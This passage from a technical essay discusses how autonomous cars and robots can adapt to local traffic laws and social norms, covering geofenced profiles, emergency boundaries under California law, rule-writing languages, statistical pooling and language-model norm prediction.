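This order assumes that the car reads signs correctly. If it misreads a 25 as an 85, the sign should not override the map. Following the lower limit until the next sign guards against such errors, but the car should not always follow the stricter source, because some signs permit what a general rule bans. New York City bans turns on red unless a sign allows them, and a car that followed the ban at a corner with such a sign would hold up the drivers behind it. If the car is confident that it has read a specific sign correctly, the sign should override the general rule, whether the sign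 is stricter or more lenient.

Lawmakers have also considered the opposite rule for speed. A California bill from the 2023–2024 session, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required speed-warning systems in new cars to apply the higher of two conflicting speed limits. This is reasonable for a device that warns a human driver, since false warnings would teach people to ignore it, but much less suitable for a car that sets its own speed.

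Ranking local habit below the law is also debatable. The DMV requires vehicles to obey the vehicle code and local ordinances, except where breaking them is necessary to enhance safety. A company might argue that driving 25 mph among cars going 35 is dangerous. That may sometimes be true on a highway, but if the exception covered every street where people speed, the learned habit would effectively replace the limit. Designers could restrict the exception to particular maneuvers, such as crossing a solid line to get around a stopped truck.

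### Rules that engineers or riders write

*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for rules of this kind. It is designed for riders, but engineers could use it too. Each rule has a name, a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional exit trigger. In one example, the trigger is detecting another vehicle and the condition is that it is night. The car then switches to low beams and lowers its maximum speed by 5 km/h until it no longer detects a vehicle.

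The actions set parameters in the vehicle's planner, including most of the parameters in the school profile. A rule can change the maximum speed, following distance, yielding distance, and whether the car may turn right on red. The neural networks and other components that detect objects do not change.

Another example rule is meant to raise the maximum speed by 10 km/h on motorways in Madeira when there is no rain, fog or snow. But Madeira appears only in the rule's name, which the car does not interpret. The trigger is entering a motorway, so the car would apply the rule on any motorway. The rule needs a location condition, but the examples of conditions that Wang and colleagues list do not include one. Their source for the rule is a Reddit post, so it would also be sensible to record where each rule came from and have somebody check it.

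Conflicts between rules are a more serious problem. μDrive ignores a new rule if it would set a parameter to a different value from a rule already in force. For example, if a rider has a permanent rule that sets the maximum speed to 70 km/h, the car will not apply a 30 km/h rule when it reaches a school street. The rule that starts first applies, even if the later one comes from the law. Designers could fix this by using the lowest of all applicable speed caps and the longest of all applicable gaps.

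A command the rider gives during the trip switches off any active rules that conflict with it. The language has an action that makes the car ignore traffic signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest could help in emergencies. A robotaxi company would have to block that action for ordinary riders and limit several others.

Wang and colleagues tested the μDrive language by replaying ten simulated scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, had broken Chinese traffic law, crashed or failed to reach its destination. Apollo passed between 0% and 40% of the runs in each scenario on its own, and all of them with μDrive. Intervention succeeded for ten of the 16 legal requirements in a separate list. The other six involved lights or signals that the simulated car did not support.

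These results show that the rules can control the planner. They are weaker evidence that someone could write the right rules in advance, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each scenario. The researchers also used live commands for things Apollo could not detect, such as a congested intersection. One rule limited the car to 15 km/h when approaching intersections, based on advice in California's driver handbook to be prepared to slow down. The quoted passage gives no number, so the 15 km/h limit was the researchers' own interpretation.

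The delays are short enough for most uses. Speed and distance commands took effect in about 0.1 seconds. Lane-change commands took about one second because the system had to calculate a new route.

### Letting a language model read the traffic code

LLaDA avoids the work of writing rules for every city by having GPT-4 revise the driving plan to fit passages from the local driver handbook. A person or a vision model describes the scene. In the driving test, a second language-model planner converted GPT-4's guidance into a path.

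LLaDA improved driving only slightly when Li and colleagues moved a planner from Singapore to Boston. The planner's average distance from the human path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 meters, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. This is a much smaller improvement than one might expect, since people drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. Perhaps the scene already showed which side to use, or few of the recorded scenes depended on a local rule. A better test would use only scenes where the two handbooks disagree.

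Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight cases, with the relevant law in front of them. People judged that the instruction strictly followed the law in about 70% of answers, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a legal check: if these percentages refer to all 192 answers, then in at least 24 of them people rated an instruction that helpful without judging it strictly lawful.

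A safety test of LLaDA found no dangerous advice in 50 examples of each of four situations: a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a pedestrian crossing the street. Finding no errors in 50 examples is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The right advice in these situations also hardly varies between countries, so the test provides little evidence about whether LLaDA applies local rules correctly.

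One of Li and colleagues' examples appears to be a failure of this kind. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German highway, LLaDA's instruction is to move to the right. This is the American rule, and Li and colleagues say it is not standard in Germany. German drivers form a corridor by moving left if they are in the left lane and right if they are in any other lane, so a driver in the left lane who followed the instruction could block the corridor. A visitor would have no reason to doubt the instruction, because it is fluent and would be correct in California.

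Li and colleagues consider the system too slow to control a car continuously. At 13.4 m/s, a car would travel 40 meters while a model took three seconds to answer. The system's output also depends on an accurate description of the scene.

Later systems retrieve more kinds of text and separate law from advice. The system in *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches state law, city rules, the driver's manual, court cases and a short list of customs. It finds the most relevant paragraphs, then the five most relevant sentences. A language model sorts these into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, which at least keeps a custom from being treated as law. The model then labels each possible action as compliant or not, and as safe or not. The car may take only actions that are both compliant and safe.

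The Boston examples show why local text helps. Massachusetts allows a left turn on red from a one-way street onto another one-way street, but the model ruled this out until it had the relevant law. The model can also treat advice as law. At an unsigned T-intersection, it classified continuing at constant speed as a violation. The passage it had retrieved advised drivers to check that others were yielding, even when they themselves had the legal right of way.

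In another example, the system allowed a car to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road, citing a handbook line that permits this. The exemption normally covers only drivers on the opposite side of the divide from the bus, a condition the quoted line omits. A car behind the bus would have to stop. Retrieving single sentences makes this kind of error more likely, because an exception and its condition are often in different sentences.

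A different approach is to convert the law into constraints that a planner can check. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes projects that translate traffic rules into formal logic, which can express time limits such as how long a car must stop. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses language models to derive driving requirements from legal texts. It argues that vehicles break traffic law mainly because they learn to drive from data and have no equivalent of a driver's knowledge exam.

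If engineers do this before the vehicle enters a city, the language model's speed no longer matters and a lawyer can review the result. The German error would then be one wrong line in a profile, which someone could correct for the whole fleet. For now, this seems the more promising use of language models, with run-time reading as a backup for situations the profile does not cover.

### Boundaries that an authority sends

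California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets emergency officials set a boundary while vehicles are already on the road. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the relevant section of the vehicle code, which covers vehicles without a human operator on board. It took effect on July 1, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives the same date for the DMV's emergency provisions. The process has three steps:

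1. An official, such as a police officer or dispatcher, sends the manufacturer a message that identifies a location and gives an initial duration.
2. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. The official may extend the duration if necessary.

According to Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, the company must make the vehicle detour or exit within two minutes, but the statute sets that deadline only for sending the direction. The DMV's announcement states that vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter, but it doesn't specify how many minutes vehicles have to leave. It adds that a violation can lead to restriction or suspension of the manufacturer's permit.

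The difference matters because a car traveling at 13.4 m/s covers 1.6 kilometers in two minutes, so it could drive into a fire scene before its manufacturer was obliged to send anything. Companies will presumably automate the process and respond much faster, but an official at the scene cannot rely on the road being clear after two minutes.

The message may identify the location by coordinates, a street address, an intersection or any other customary method. If an official sends only the address of a burning house, the manufacturer has to decide whether its vehicles should avoid the block, the street or the neighborhood. The vehicles could obstruct fire engines if that area is too small or strand riders if it is too large. Officials and manufacturers could agree on a default, such as every road segment within 150 meters, when they set up the message system. The law gives manufacturers 30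 business days to provide the necessary information after an official asks to start using the system.

The required duration keeps a boundary from staying in place indefinitely. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill, in which officials had to notify the manufacturer once the emergency was over. If they forgot, the boundary could have remained. Under the final law, a boundary may instead expire while firefighters are still working, so a cautious manufacturer could ask the official for confirmation before reopening the area.

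The law also requires a telephone line that a remote operator answers within 30 seconds, and that operator must be able to stop the vehicle or move it as an official directs. But it does not rank these instructions. If a digital message orders cars to avoid a street and an officer there waves one through, the officer probably knows more about the situation, so it makes sense to put the person at the scene first, provided a remote operator can confirm they are an official.

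Atlanta's police use a similar arrangement but don't rely on it completely. Axios (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi slowly rolled into a closed area near a crime scene in February. The department's procedure for long closures is to request a geofence or park a patrol car across the road, because a robotaxi may not recognize crime scene tape. A parked car works even if the geofence request never arrives.

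### What fleets reveal about local behavior

Outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial fleets use profiles learned from local drivers. Axios advises riders not to expect a Waymo to speed, because it follows the rules of the road and does not mimic other drivers. This suggests that a Waymo does not raise its maximum speed to match local traffic. But a vehicle could obey every speed limit and still learn from local driving records how large a gap to leave or how long to wait at a four-way stop.

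California's required disclosures would not settle the question. A manufacturer must notify local authorities of its design domain, the roads it will use, the start date, and the days and hours of operation. The notice does not have to cover following gaps, yielding rules, or whether either varies between neighborhoods. Manufacturers also send the DMV a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but they only have to describe the non-proprietary parts of the system's design. Companies do not always volunteer such details either. For example, TNW reports that Waymo did not say whether its cars in Denver would drive in snow.

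### School drop-off and school buses

Near schools, a profile must account for what people are doing as well as the place and time. In January 2026, outside a California elementary school, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Axios, Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Police did not report any injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation.

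Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert, told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted beforehand to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. A geofenced behavior profile would do the first by lowering the car's speed on that street at drop-off time, and an access geofence would do the second by keeping the car off the street.

Waymo's figures give a rough estimate of how much a profile might have helped. Under constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started at √253, or just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. The invented profile's 15 mph cap would therefore have been enough if the car had detected the child at the same distance and braked as hard. The estimate ignores the child's movement and relies on Waymo's account. Still, it suggests that the most important choice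 was the car's speed, which is left out when the car's reaction is compared with a human's at the same speed.

School buses are harder because the place where the rule applies moves with the bus. In October 2025, the same agency opened an investigation after somebody recorded a Waymo illegally passing a school bus in Atlanta. An agency spokesperson told Axios in February 2026 that the case was still open. A fixed geofence around schools would not cover a bus that stops on a residential street several miles away. A time window would help a little, but buses also carry pupils on trips during the day. The profile instead needs to respond to an event, such as detecting a bus with flashing red lights, and then check whether the road is divided and which side the bus is on. State law then determines whether the car must stop.

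Enforcement could provide data on such mistakes. According to the Atlanta procedure, the courts cannot process a traffic citation for a vehicle with no human operator, so officers write a report instead. California police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer has to report to the DMV. Together, these notices would show where local profiles fail, although they would miss violations that no officer saw.

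### Switching before the line

A profile that starts exactly at the boundary starts too late, because a car needs time and distance to slow down. The distance at which it has to switch is

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a + v₀t + e

where v₀ is the current speed, v₁ the new limit, a the rate of braking, t the delay before the car responds and e the largest expected error in its position. Comfortable braking is about 1.5 m/s². With a delay of one second and a position error of 10 meters, the distances are:

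| Change in speed | Braking | Delay | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 15 mph (13.4 to 6.7 m/s) | 45 m | 13 m | 10 m | 68 m |
| 40 to 15 mph (17.9 to 6.7 m/s) | 92 m | 18 m | 10 m | 120 m |
| 30 mph to a stop | 60 m | 13 m | 10 m | 83 m |

In the first case, a car that waited until the line to switch profiles would still be above the limit 58 meters into the school zone, even with perfect positioning. If the car switches early and its position estimate turns out to be exact, it reaches 15 mph 10 meters before the line and loses only about 0.7 seconds.

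On the way out, the car should keep the lower limit until it is sure it has left, at least 10 meters past the line. Having separate points for entering and leaving also prevents flicker, where a car near a boundary keeps changing profiles. Without them, suppose a street runs exactly along a boundary and the car estimates its position ten times a second, with independent errors. About half the estimates would fall on each side, so the car would change profiles around five times a second. Real position errors are correlated from one moment to the next, which slows the switching but does not stop it. Assigning each road segment to one profile also helps, because a car that stays on the same segment doesn't need to switch.

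Some rules, such as whether a driver may turn right on red, depend on where the intersection is, so they should be tied to the intersection rather than to the vehicle's position. Otherwise, a car waiting just outside the New York City limit for a light just inside it could apply the wrong rule. A car should also finish a turn under the profile it started with, unless an emergency order requires it to stop.

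Stale maps cause errors that better positioning cannot fix. The DMV requires manufacturers to update their systems by the date a traffic law or local ordinance changes, and to have a process for continually updating maps. A map refreshed every 30 days would miss that date by 15 days on average, if changes fall evenly through the month. Profiles can avoid this by storing future rules with a start date. For example, a map could already include the twelve San Francisco intersections scheduled to get no-turn-on-red signs. The signs may still go up early or late, so a sign the car detects should override the stored date.

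Privately owned cars may miss an update because the owner has not installed it. California's rules bar the manufacturer from letting the system drive on public roads until the car has the released updates. This is safer than driving with an outdated profile, but it could surprise an owner who wants to go to work.

If the car loses its satellite signal, it can estimate its position from wheel and motion sensors, but the error grows with distance. With a drift of 2%, driving 500 meters through a tunnel adds 10 meters to e, so the car would have to switch 78 meters before the school zone instead of 68. If the error becomes so large that several profiles could apply, the car can combine their strictest values: the lowest speed cap, the longest gap and only the maneuvers that all of them permit.

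This works for short periods, but some profiles cannot be combined, for example when one requires a minimum speed that another forbids. The car would then have to pull over and stop. Stopping inside a tunnel can be more dangerous than driving with a slightly wrong speed limit, so the profile for the road before the tunnel should specify a safe place to stop on the other side.

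## Handling contexts with little or no data

A designer who adds ten yes-or-no variables to z, such as rain, darkness or a school nearby, creates 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. Spread evenly, 10,000 driving records would give each context about ten, but real records cluster. Suppose each variable is "yes" in 10% of records, independently of the others:

| Variables that are "yes" | Number of contexts | Expected records in each |
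|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,487 |
| 1 | 10 | 387 |
| 2 | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | 120 | 5 |
| 4 or more | 848 | 0.15 on average |

The first 56 contexts hold 93% of the records, while the last 848 hold about 128 in total. Ten times as much data would still leave those 848 with an average of 1.5 records each.

Data is scarcest for combinations of conditions. In a dataset of 10,000 records where each yes/no variable is "yes" in 1,000, there are plenty of records to estimate the effect of a single variable, such as rain. But norms in NormBank typically have two or three conditions, and if the variables are independent, any particular three are all "yes" in only about ten records. Designers can fit an effect for each variable and for a few important pairs, but for most full combinations they have to use data from elsewhere.

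### Partial pooling

The standard way to borrow is partial pooling, which combines a context's own average with the average over all contexts:

estimate = w · ȳ + (1 − w) · m,  where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here ȳ is the average of the n ratings in the context, and m is the average over all contexts. Ratings within a context have standard deviation σ, and the contexts' true averages have standard deviation τ around m. The overall average m carries as much weight as σ²/τ² ratings from the context.

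Suppose m is 6 on the 0 to 9 scale, σ is 2 and τ is 1, so σ²/τ² is 4. A context with four ratings that average 2 gets w = 4/8 and an estimate of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.0. With 40 ratings and the same average, w is 40/44 and the estimate is about 2.4. A context with no ratings gets an estimate of 6.

Across many contexts, partial pooling is more accurate than either simple alternative. With four ratings per context, its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with σ²/n = 1 for using each context's own average and τ² = 1 for using the overall mean of 6 everywhere.

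Designers can estimate σ from the spread of ratings within contexts. To estimate τ, they have to subtract the noise from the variance between context averages. If averages of four ratings have a variance of 2 and σ²/n = 1, then τ² = 2 − 1 = 1. Real norms may need more pooling than in this example. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, estimate that noise makes up about a fifth of the variation between national averages in the 90-society survey, where the median average combines 54 ratings. That gives w = 0.8 and a σ²/τ² ratio of about 13, so four ratings from a new country would get a weight of just under a quarter.

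However, partial pooling understates strict local norms that few people have reported. If the true average in the example is 2, four ratings will produce an estimate of 4.0 on average. The model assumes that contexts follow a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, so an average as low as 2 should occur in only about one context in 30,000, and it treats the four ratings as mostly noise. A robot that avoids actions with an estimated rating below 3 would need 13 ratings before it stopped taking the action. Contexts with strict norms, such as a funeral or a courtroom in session, are also often rare, so they are the most likely to have few ratings.

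Data can be missing because a norm is strict. In Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, for example, the 90-society survey left out the questions about kissing. Filling these gaps with the average of the other countries would probably make the estimates far too permissive.

Replacing the bell curve with a distribution that allows occasional extreme contexts reduces the problem, because the estimate for an unusual context then needs less data to move toward that context's own average. Laws, signs and direct instructions should stay out of the pooling because they are not samples of opinion. A single sign banning a turn is enough to prohibit it at that corner, however lenient the rest of the city is.

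### Grouping contexts into levels

The estimate for a street can also be pulled toward the average for its district, and the district's toward the average for its city. Suppose a delivery robot plays a chime when it arrives. People across the city rate the chime 6 on average, and four people on one street rate it 2. The street is in a hospital district where the average is 3 and the streets differ with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Then σ²/τ² is 4/0.25 = 16, w is 4/20 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. This is much closer to 2 than the earlier estimate of 4.0, even though the street's own ratings get less weight. A street in the district with no ratings of its own would start at 3 instead of 6.

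Grouping settings only helps if those in the same group have similar norms. If they are grouped by area, a street of nightclubs next to the hospital would get an estimate that is far too strict. Types of place, such as hospitals or libraries, may therefore make better groups than areas, which is consistent with the clusters of settings that Price found.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a hierarchical model of this kind for people within a group. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks people which of two groups it should save. The model works as follows:

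1. It describes each outcome by 18 features of those saved, such as how many are young, old or doctors.
2. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum.
3. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵁ), where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course.
4. Each person's weights are a draw from a bell curve around the group's average weights, which represent the group norm.

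The last step pools the data, so a person who has given few answers gets weights close to the group's. The model also estimates which weights go together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about one helps predict the other. The same approach would work for norms. Suppose ratings of phone calls and loud talking have a correlation of 0.8 across settings and equal variance. Learning that phone calls are 2 points less acceptable than usual in one setting then lowers the estimate for loud talking there by 1.6 points, even if no one has rated loud talking in that setting.

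Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight judgments per person and predicted the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew. A version without the group level did not improve, because it could not use one person's judgments to help predict another's. However, Kim and colleagues drew each sample at random from the whole website and treated its users as one group, so the test does not show that countries or cities are the right groups. The judgments were also about whom a car should kill, which is very different from everyday manners.

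They also found that people took longer to choose when the model scored the options as nearly equal. Where answers are scarce, response times could help show how firmly people hold a norm.

### Learning constraints across tasks

Demonstrations are harder to pool than ratings because a few demonstrations can be consistent with many different constraints. Suppose the only record from a new building shows a porter walking from the entrance to the elevator. A method that infers constraints from what people avoid could mark the café, the stairs and every other corridor as off limits.

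Records of other errands in the same building can correct this. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that several tasks share the same constraint and that each task's cost function is known. The method computes routes with a lower cost than the demonstrated ones. Each of these must break the constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The method then marks the areas that must be off limits to explain all the evidence. These areas are guaranteed to be part of the constraint.

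Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks. It alternates between two steps. First, a planner finds the most rewarding behavior for each task under the current constraint. Then the method picks the constraint c that best separates the planner from the experts over all tasks together, by maximizing

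Σₖ [ cost of the planner's behavior in task k under c − cost of the expert's behavior in task k under c ]

An area that an expert enters on any of the errands raises the second term, which counts against forbidding it.

They tested this in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for doing so. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. A constraint network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them by taking the average or the maximum also failed. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. A company that trains separate constraint models for deliveries, pickups and patrols, then merges them, might therefore lose most of the benefit of having data from several tasks.

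For a new city, this suggests recording varied trips before recording the same trip many times. The trips must also give people a reason to break the norm. For example, records of drivers who only go straight contain no information about turning right on red. As a rough guide to quantity, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks in Kim and colleagues' analysis.

Their method requires a known reward for each task and assumes that the constraint is the same across tasks, so it suits many errands in one building better than many cities with different rules. For constraints that are similar but not identical, researchers use meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of other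 tasks to narrow down the possible rewards for a new one. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) inferred the reward from a single demonstration, without labels showing which training demonstrations belonged to the same task.

Both of these learn only rewards. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting point for the cost function as well. In a new task, their method chooses the cost parameters η that minimize

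misfit to the demonstrations + (λ/2) · ‖η − ω‖²

where ω is the starting point from the training tasks and λ sets how strongly it pulls. This is closely related to partial pooling. If η were a single number, and the misfit were the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², then λ = 1/τ² would give exactly the pooling formula. One difference matters as data accumulate. Liu and Zhu average over the demonstrations instead of adding them up, so with a fixed λ, the pull toward ω is as strong after 100 demonstrations as after one. Designers who keep collecting records would have to lower λ.

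Liu and Zhu tested the method on a real drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained on 50 layouts and tested on ten new ones, with one demonstration each:

| What the drone started with | Reached the goal safely | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned starting points for reward and constraint | 96% | 2% |
| One model fitted to all training tasks | 71% | 11% |
| Nothing from other tasks | 62% | 16% |
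| Learned starting point for reward only | 45% | 33% |

Having prior information about drones' usual goals, but not about what they avoid, was worse than having no prior information. A norm model that reuses goals from other cities should probably reuse those cities' constraints too.

These are physical obstacles, which a demonstrator has to go around, whereas a social norm can be broken. Liu and Zhu also prove that the error can be small if the new task is close to the training tasks, meaning that experts visit similar states and take similar actions in both. The proof guarantees little for a task far from the training tasks. A company cannot measure how close a new city is to its training cities without records from the new city. If it trained only on cities where people drive on the right, the proof would guarantee little for London, where people drive on the left.

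Designers might prefer to keep the reward learned in San Francisco and add New York's ban on turning. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is safe in general only if the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant. A reward that only reproduces San Francisco's driving may lead to different behavior than the true reward would once the constraints change.

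### Filling the gaps with a language model

When nobody has rated or demonstrated any behavior in a context, a language model can still predict what is appropriate there, because people have written a great deal about how to behave. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested this on the recent American version of the behavior matrix, which has 555 scenarios and 555 participants. They asked each model five times to estimate the average rating for every scenario, then measured how far its mean answer was from the participants' actual average.

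GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points on the 0 to 9 scale. All 555 participants were further off. When the researchers rounded its answers to whole numbers, which the participants had to use, it was still closer than 553 of them. With the same rounding, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8% of the participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

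The comparison favors the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who dislikes singing in the park is not wrong about the norm just because others enjoy it. A more useful measure is how many ratings a prediction can replace. Each scenario had about 40 ratings and the averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. The average of roughly six ratings would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5's prediction. Such a prediction is valuable in a context with no ratings but adds little in one with 50.

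Some of the misses were very large. The table gives the people's average and each model's error:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
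| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 for reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that it treated reading as a private activity during the service, whereas people thought of reading hymns and scripture. Mumbling generally sounds bad, but it is the considerate way to talk at the movies. Films may also show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences welcome. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

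Comparing several models would expose only some of these errors. The predictions for reading in church range from about 2.4 to 8.1, so a designer would know to check. For mumbling, all four models are wrong, but their predictions all fall between 1.0 and 1.9, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. If the models are about equally accurate, averaging all four would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, whereas averaging four independent estimates would halve it.

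*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, corrects the unfair comparison by asking 320 people to estimate the American average themselves. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person. Averaging several people's estimates helped a lot because people make different mistakes, but averaging several models' estimates helped little. Combinations of people and models did best.

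Partial pooling is a simple way to combine them, with the model's prediction replacing m and counting as six ratings. For reading in church, six real ratings averaging 6.43 would move GPT-4.5's estimate from 2.73 to 4.58. This is a big improvement for six ratings, but the estimate is still almost 2 points too low.

### Predictions outside the United States

Designers mostly need predictions for places without surveys, where the evidence is much weaker. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating people from a named society would give. They compared the answers with human ratings from the 90-society survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.

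The models' estimates varied too little between societies, with a standard deviation 43% to 49% of the real one. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise.

GPT-5's low correlation (0.27) and narrow relative spread (0.49) compound, and multiplying them gives 0.13. If a society is one point stricter than average about something, GPT-5's estimate will typically be only about 0.13 points lower. This understates strict local norms even more than partial pooling with four ratings does.

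Doubling the differences that the model predicts would restore the real spread but make the predictions worse. Dividing 0.27 by 0.49 gives 0.55, so when GPT-5 predicts that two societies differ by 1 point, the actual difference is only about 0.55 points on average. The predicted differences are too small overall, but they are also mostly in the wrong places, which rescaling cannot fix.

Prompting in the language of the local survey helped somewhat, raising the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the answers were closest or second closest to the model's picture of the United States. A developer who doesn't name a country will therefore tend to get the model's version of American norms.

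Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Perhaps people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behavior. The models' errors were also larger in less developed societies, though most of this gap disappeared after Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual and how varied each society's ratings were. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a related pattern in a study of moral values, where models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones.

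Some of the apparent error could come from the survey's sample, which was mostly students. But telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers, and comparing its predictions with students' ratings, raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Later models may do better, although GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than GPT-5 here, possibly because it answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used.

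A small statistical model may work better than a language model for estimating norms in countries with little data. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predict a norm from how much moral concern the behavior raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive the society is to that type. Their model explained 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviors in 42 societies. That figure seems to include the differences between one behavior and another that are much the same in every society, so it isn't comparable with the correlations above. But the model needs only a few numbers for each new society, which a short survey could supply.

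### When no estimate is good enough

When the estimate is too uncertain to act on, the system can ask someone, hand the decision to a person, or apply the strictest norm that might hold.

A robot can choose between acting, refusing and asking by comparing their expected losses. Suppose the loss is 10 for breaking a norm, 2 for refusing needlessly, and 1 for asking, which always gets the right answer. If p is the probability that the action is forbidden, the expected loss is 10p for acting and 2(1 − p) for refusing. The robot should act if p is below 10%, refuse if it is above 50%, and ask in between.

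This rule is only as reliable as p. In the pooling example, the estimate after four ratings was 4.0, and the formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.7. The estimated chance that the true average is below 3 is therefore only 8%, and the robot would go ahead without asking, although the true average is 2. A simple safeguard is to ask whenever the context's own ratings and the pooled estimate lead to different decisions, as 2 and 4.0 do here.

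Asking takes people's time and attention. It suits a household robot, like the humanoid that asked about each room, much better than a car at an intersection, because the household robot can use the answer for years. The robot also has to distinguish opinions from instructions. A visitor's opinion about talking in the library is one noisy rating, which would get a weight of only 1/5 in the pooling example, but a librarian's answer is an instruction that the robot should follow at once.

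Deferring means handing the decision to someone such as a remote operator, which takes staff and time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 defers once every 20 minutes, and each case takes one minute, 50 operators are busy at any moment, and more must be on duty for the peaks. The operators may also be in another city and not know the local customs missing from the car's model. The car still needs a safe default action while it waits.

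The stricter norm can be that default. At a red light in an unfamiliar city, waiting may mean a half-minute delay and some honking, while turning may be illegal. But too much caution can make a system useless. In the maze used by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, the single-task model forbade whatever was not in its training data and blocked most of the errands. Kim, Swamy and colleagues also discuss a method by David Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behavior as unsafe and only recombines demonstrated behavior. This method doesn't require a known reward, but it may do very badly on a new task.

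In some situations, neither option is stricter. When an ambulance approaches on a highway, whether a driver should move left depends on the lane and the country, and staying put may be the worst choice. Silence can likewise be rude when a host expects a greeting. The system needs the local norm in these cases, so designers should look it up or ask local people before deployment.

Defaulting to the stricter norm also tends to keep data scarce. People complain when a robot is too loud, but they rarely tell a silent one that it may speak. A robot that always chooses silence could work in a place for years without learning that talking is fine there. If designers use the stricter norm as a default, they should have the system occasionally ask whether something is allowed, even when it could safely refuse.

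## Testing whether the model responds to context correctly

A norm model can score well on a test set without using the context. If 90% of a fleet's red-light records come from San Francisco and 10% from New York, a model that turns right on red everywhere acts legally in 90% of them. Four tests can detect such a model. Swapping context variables comes first because it needs only a trained model and edited inputs. Holding out contexts requires retraining the model, and measuring the error in each context requires extra records from rare contexts.

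### Change only the relevant context

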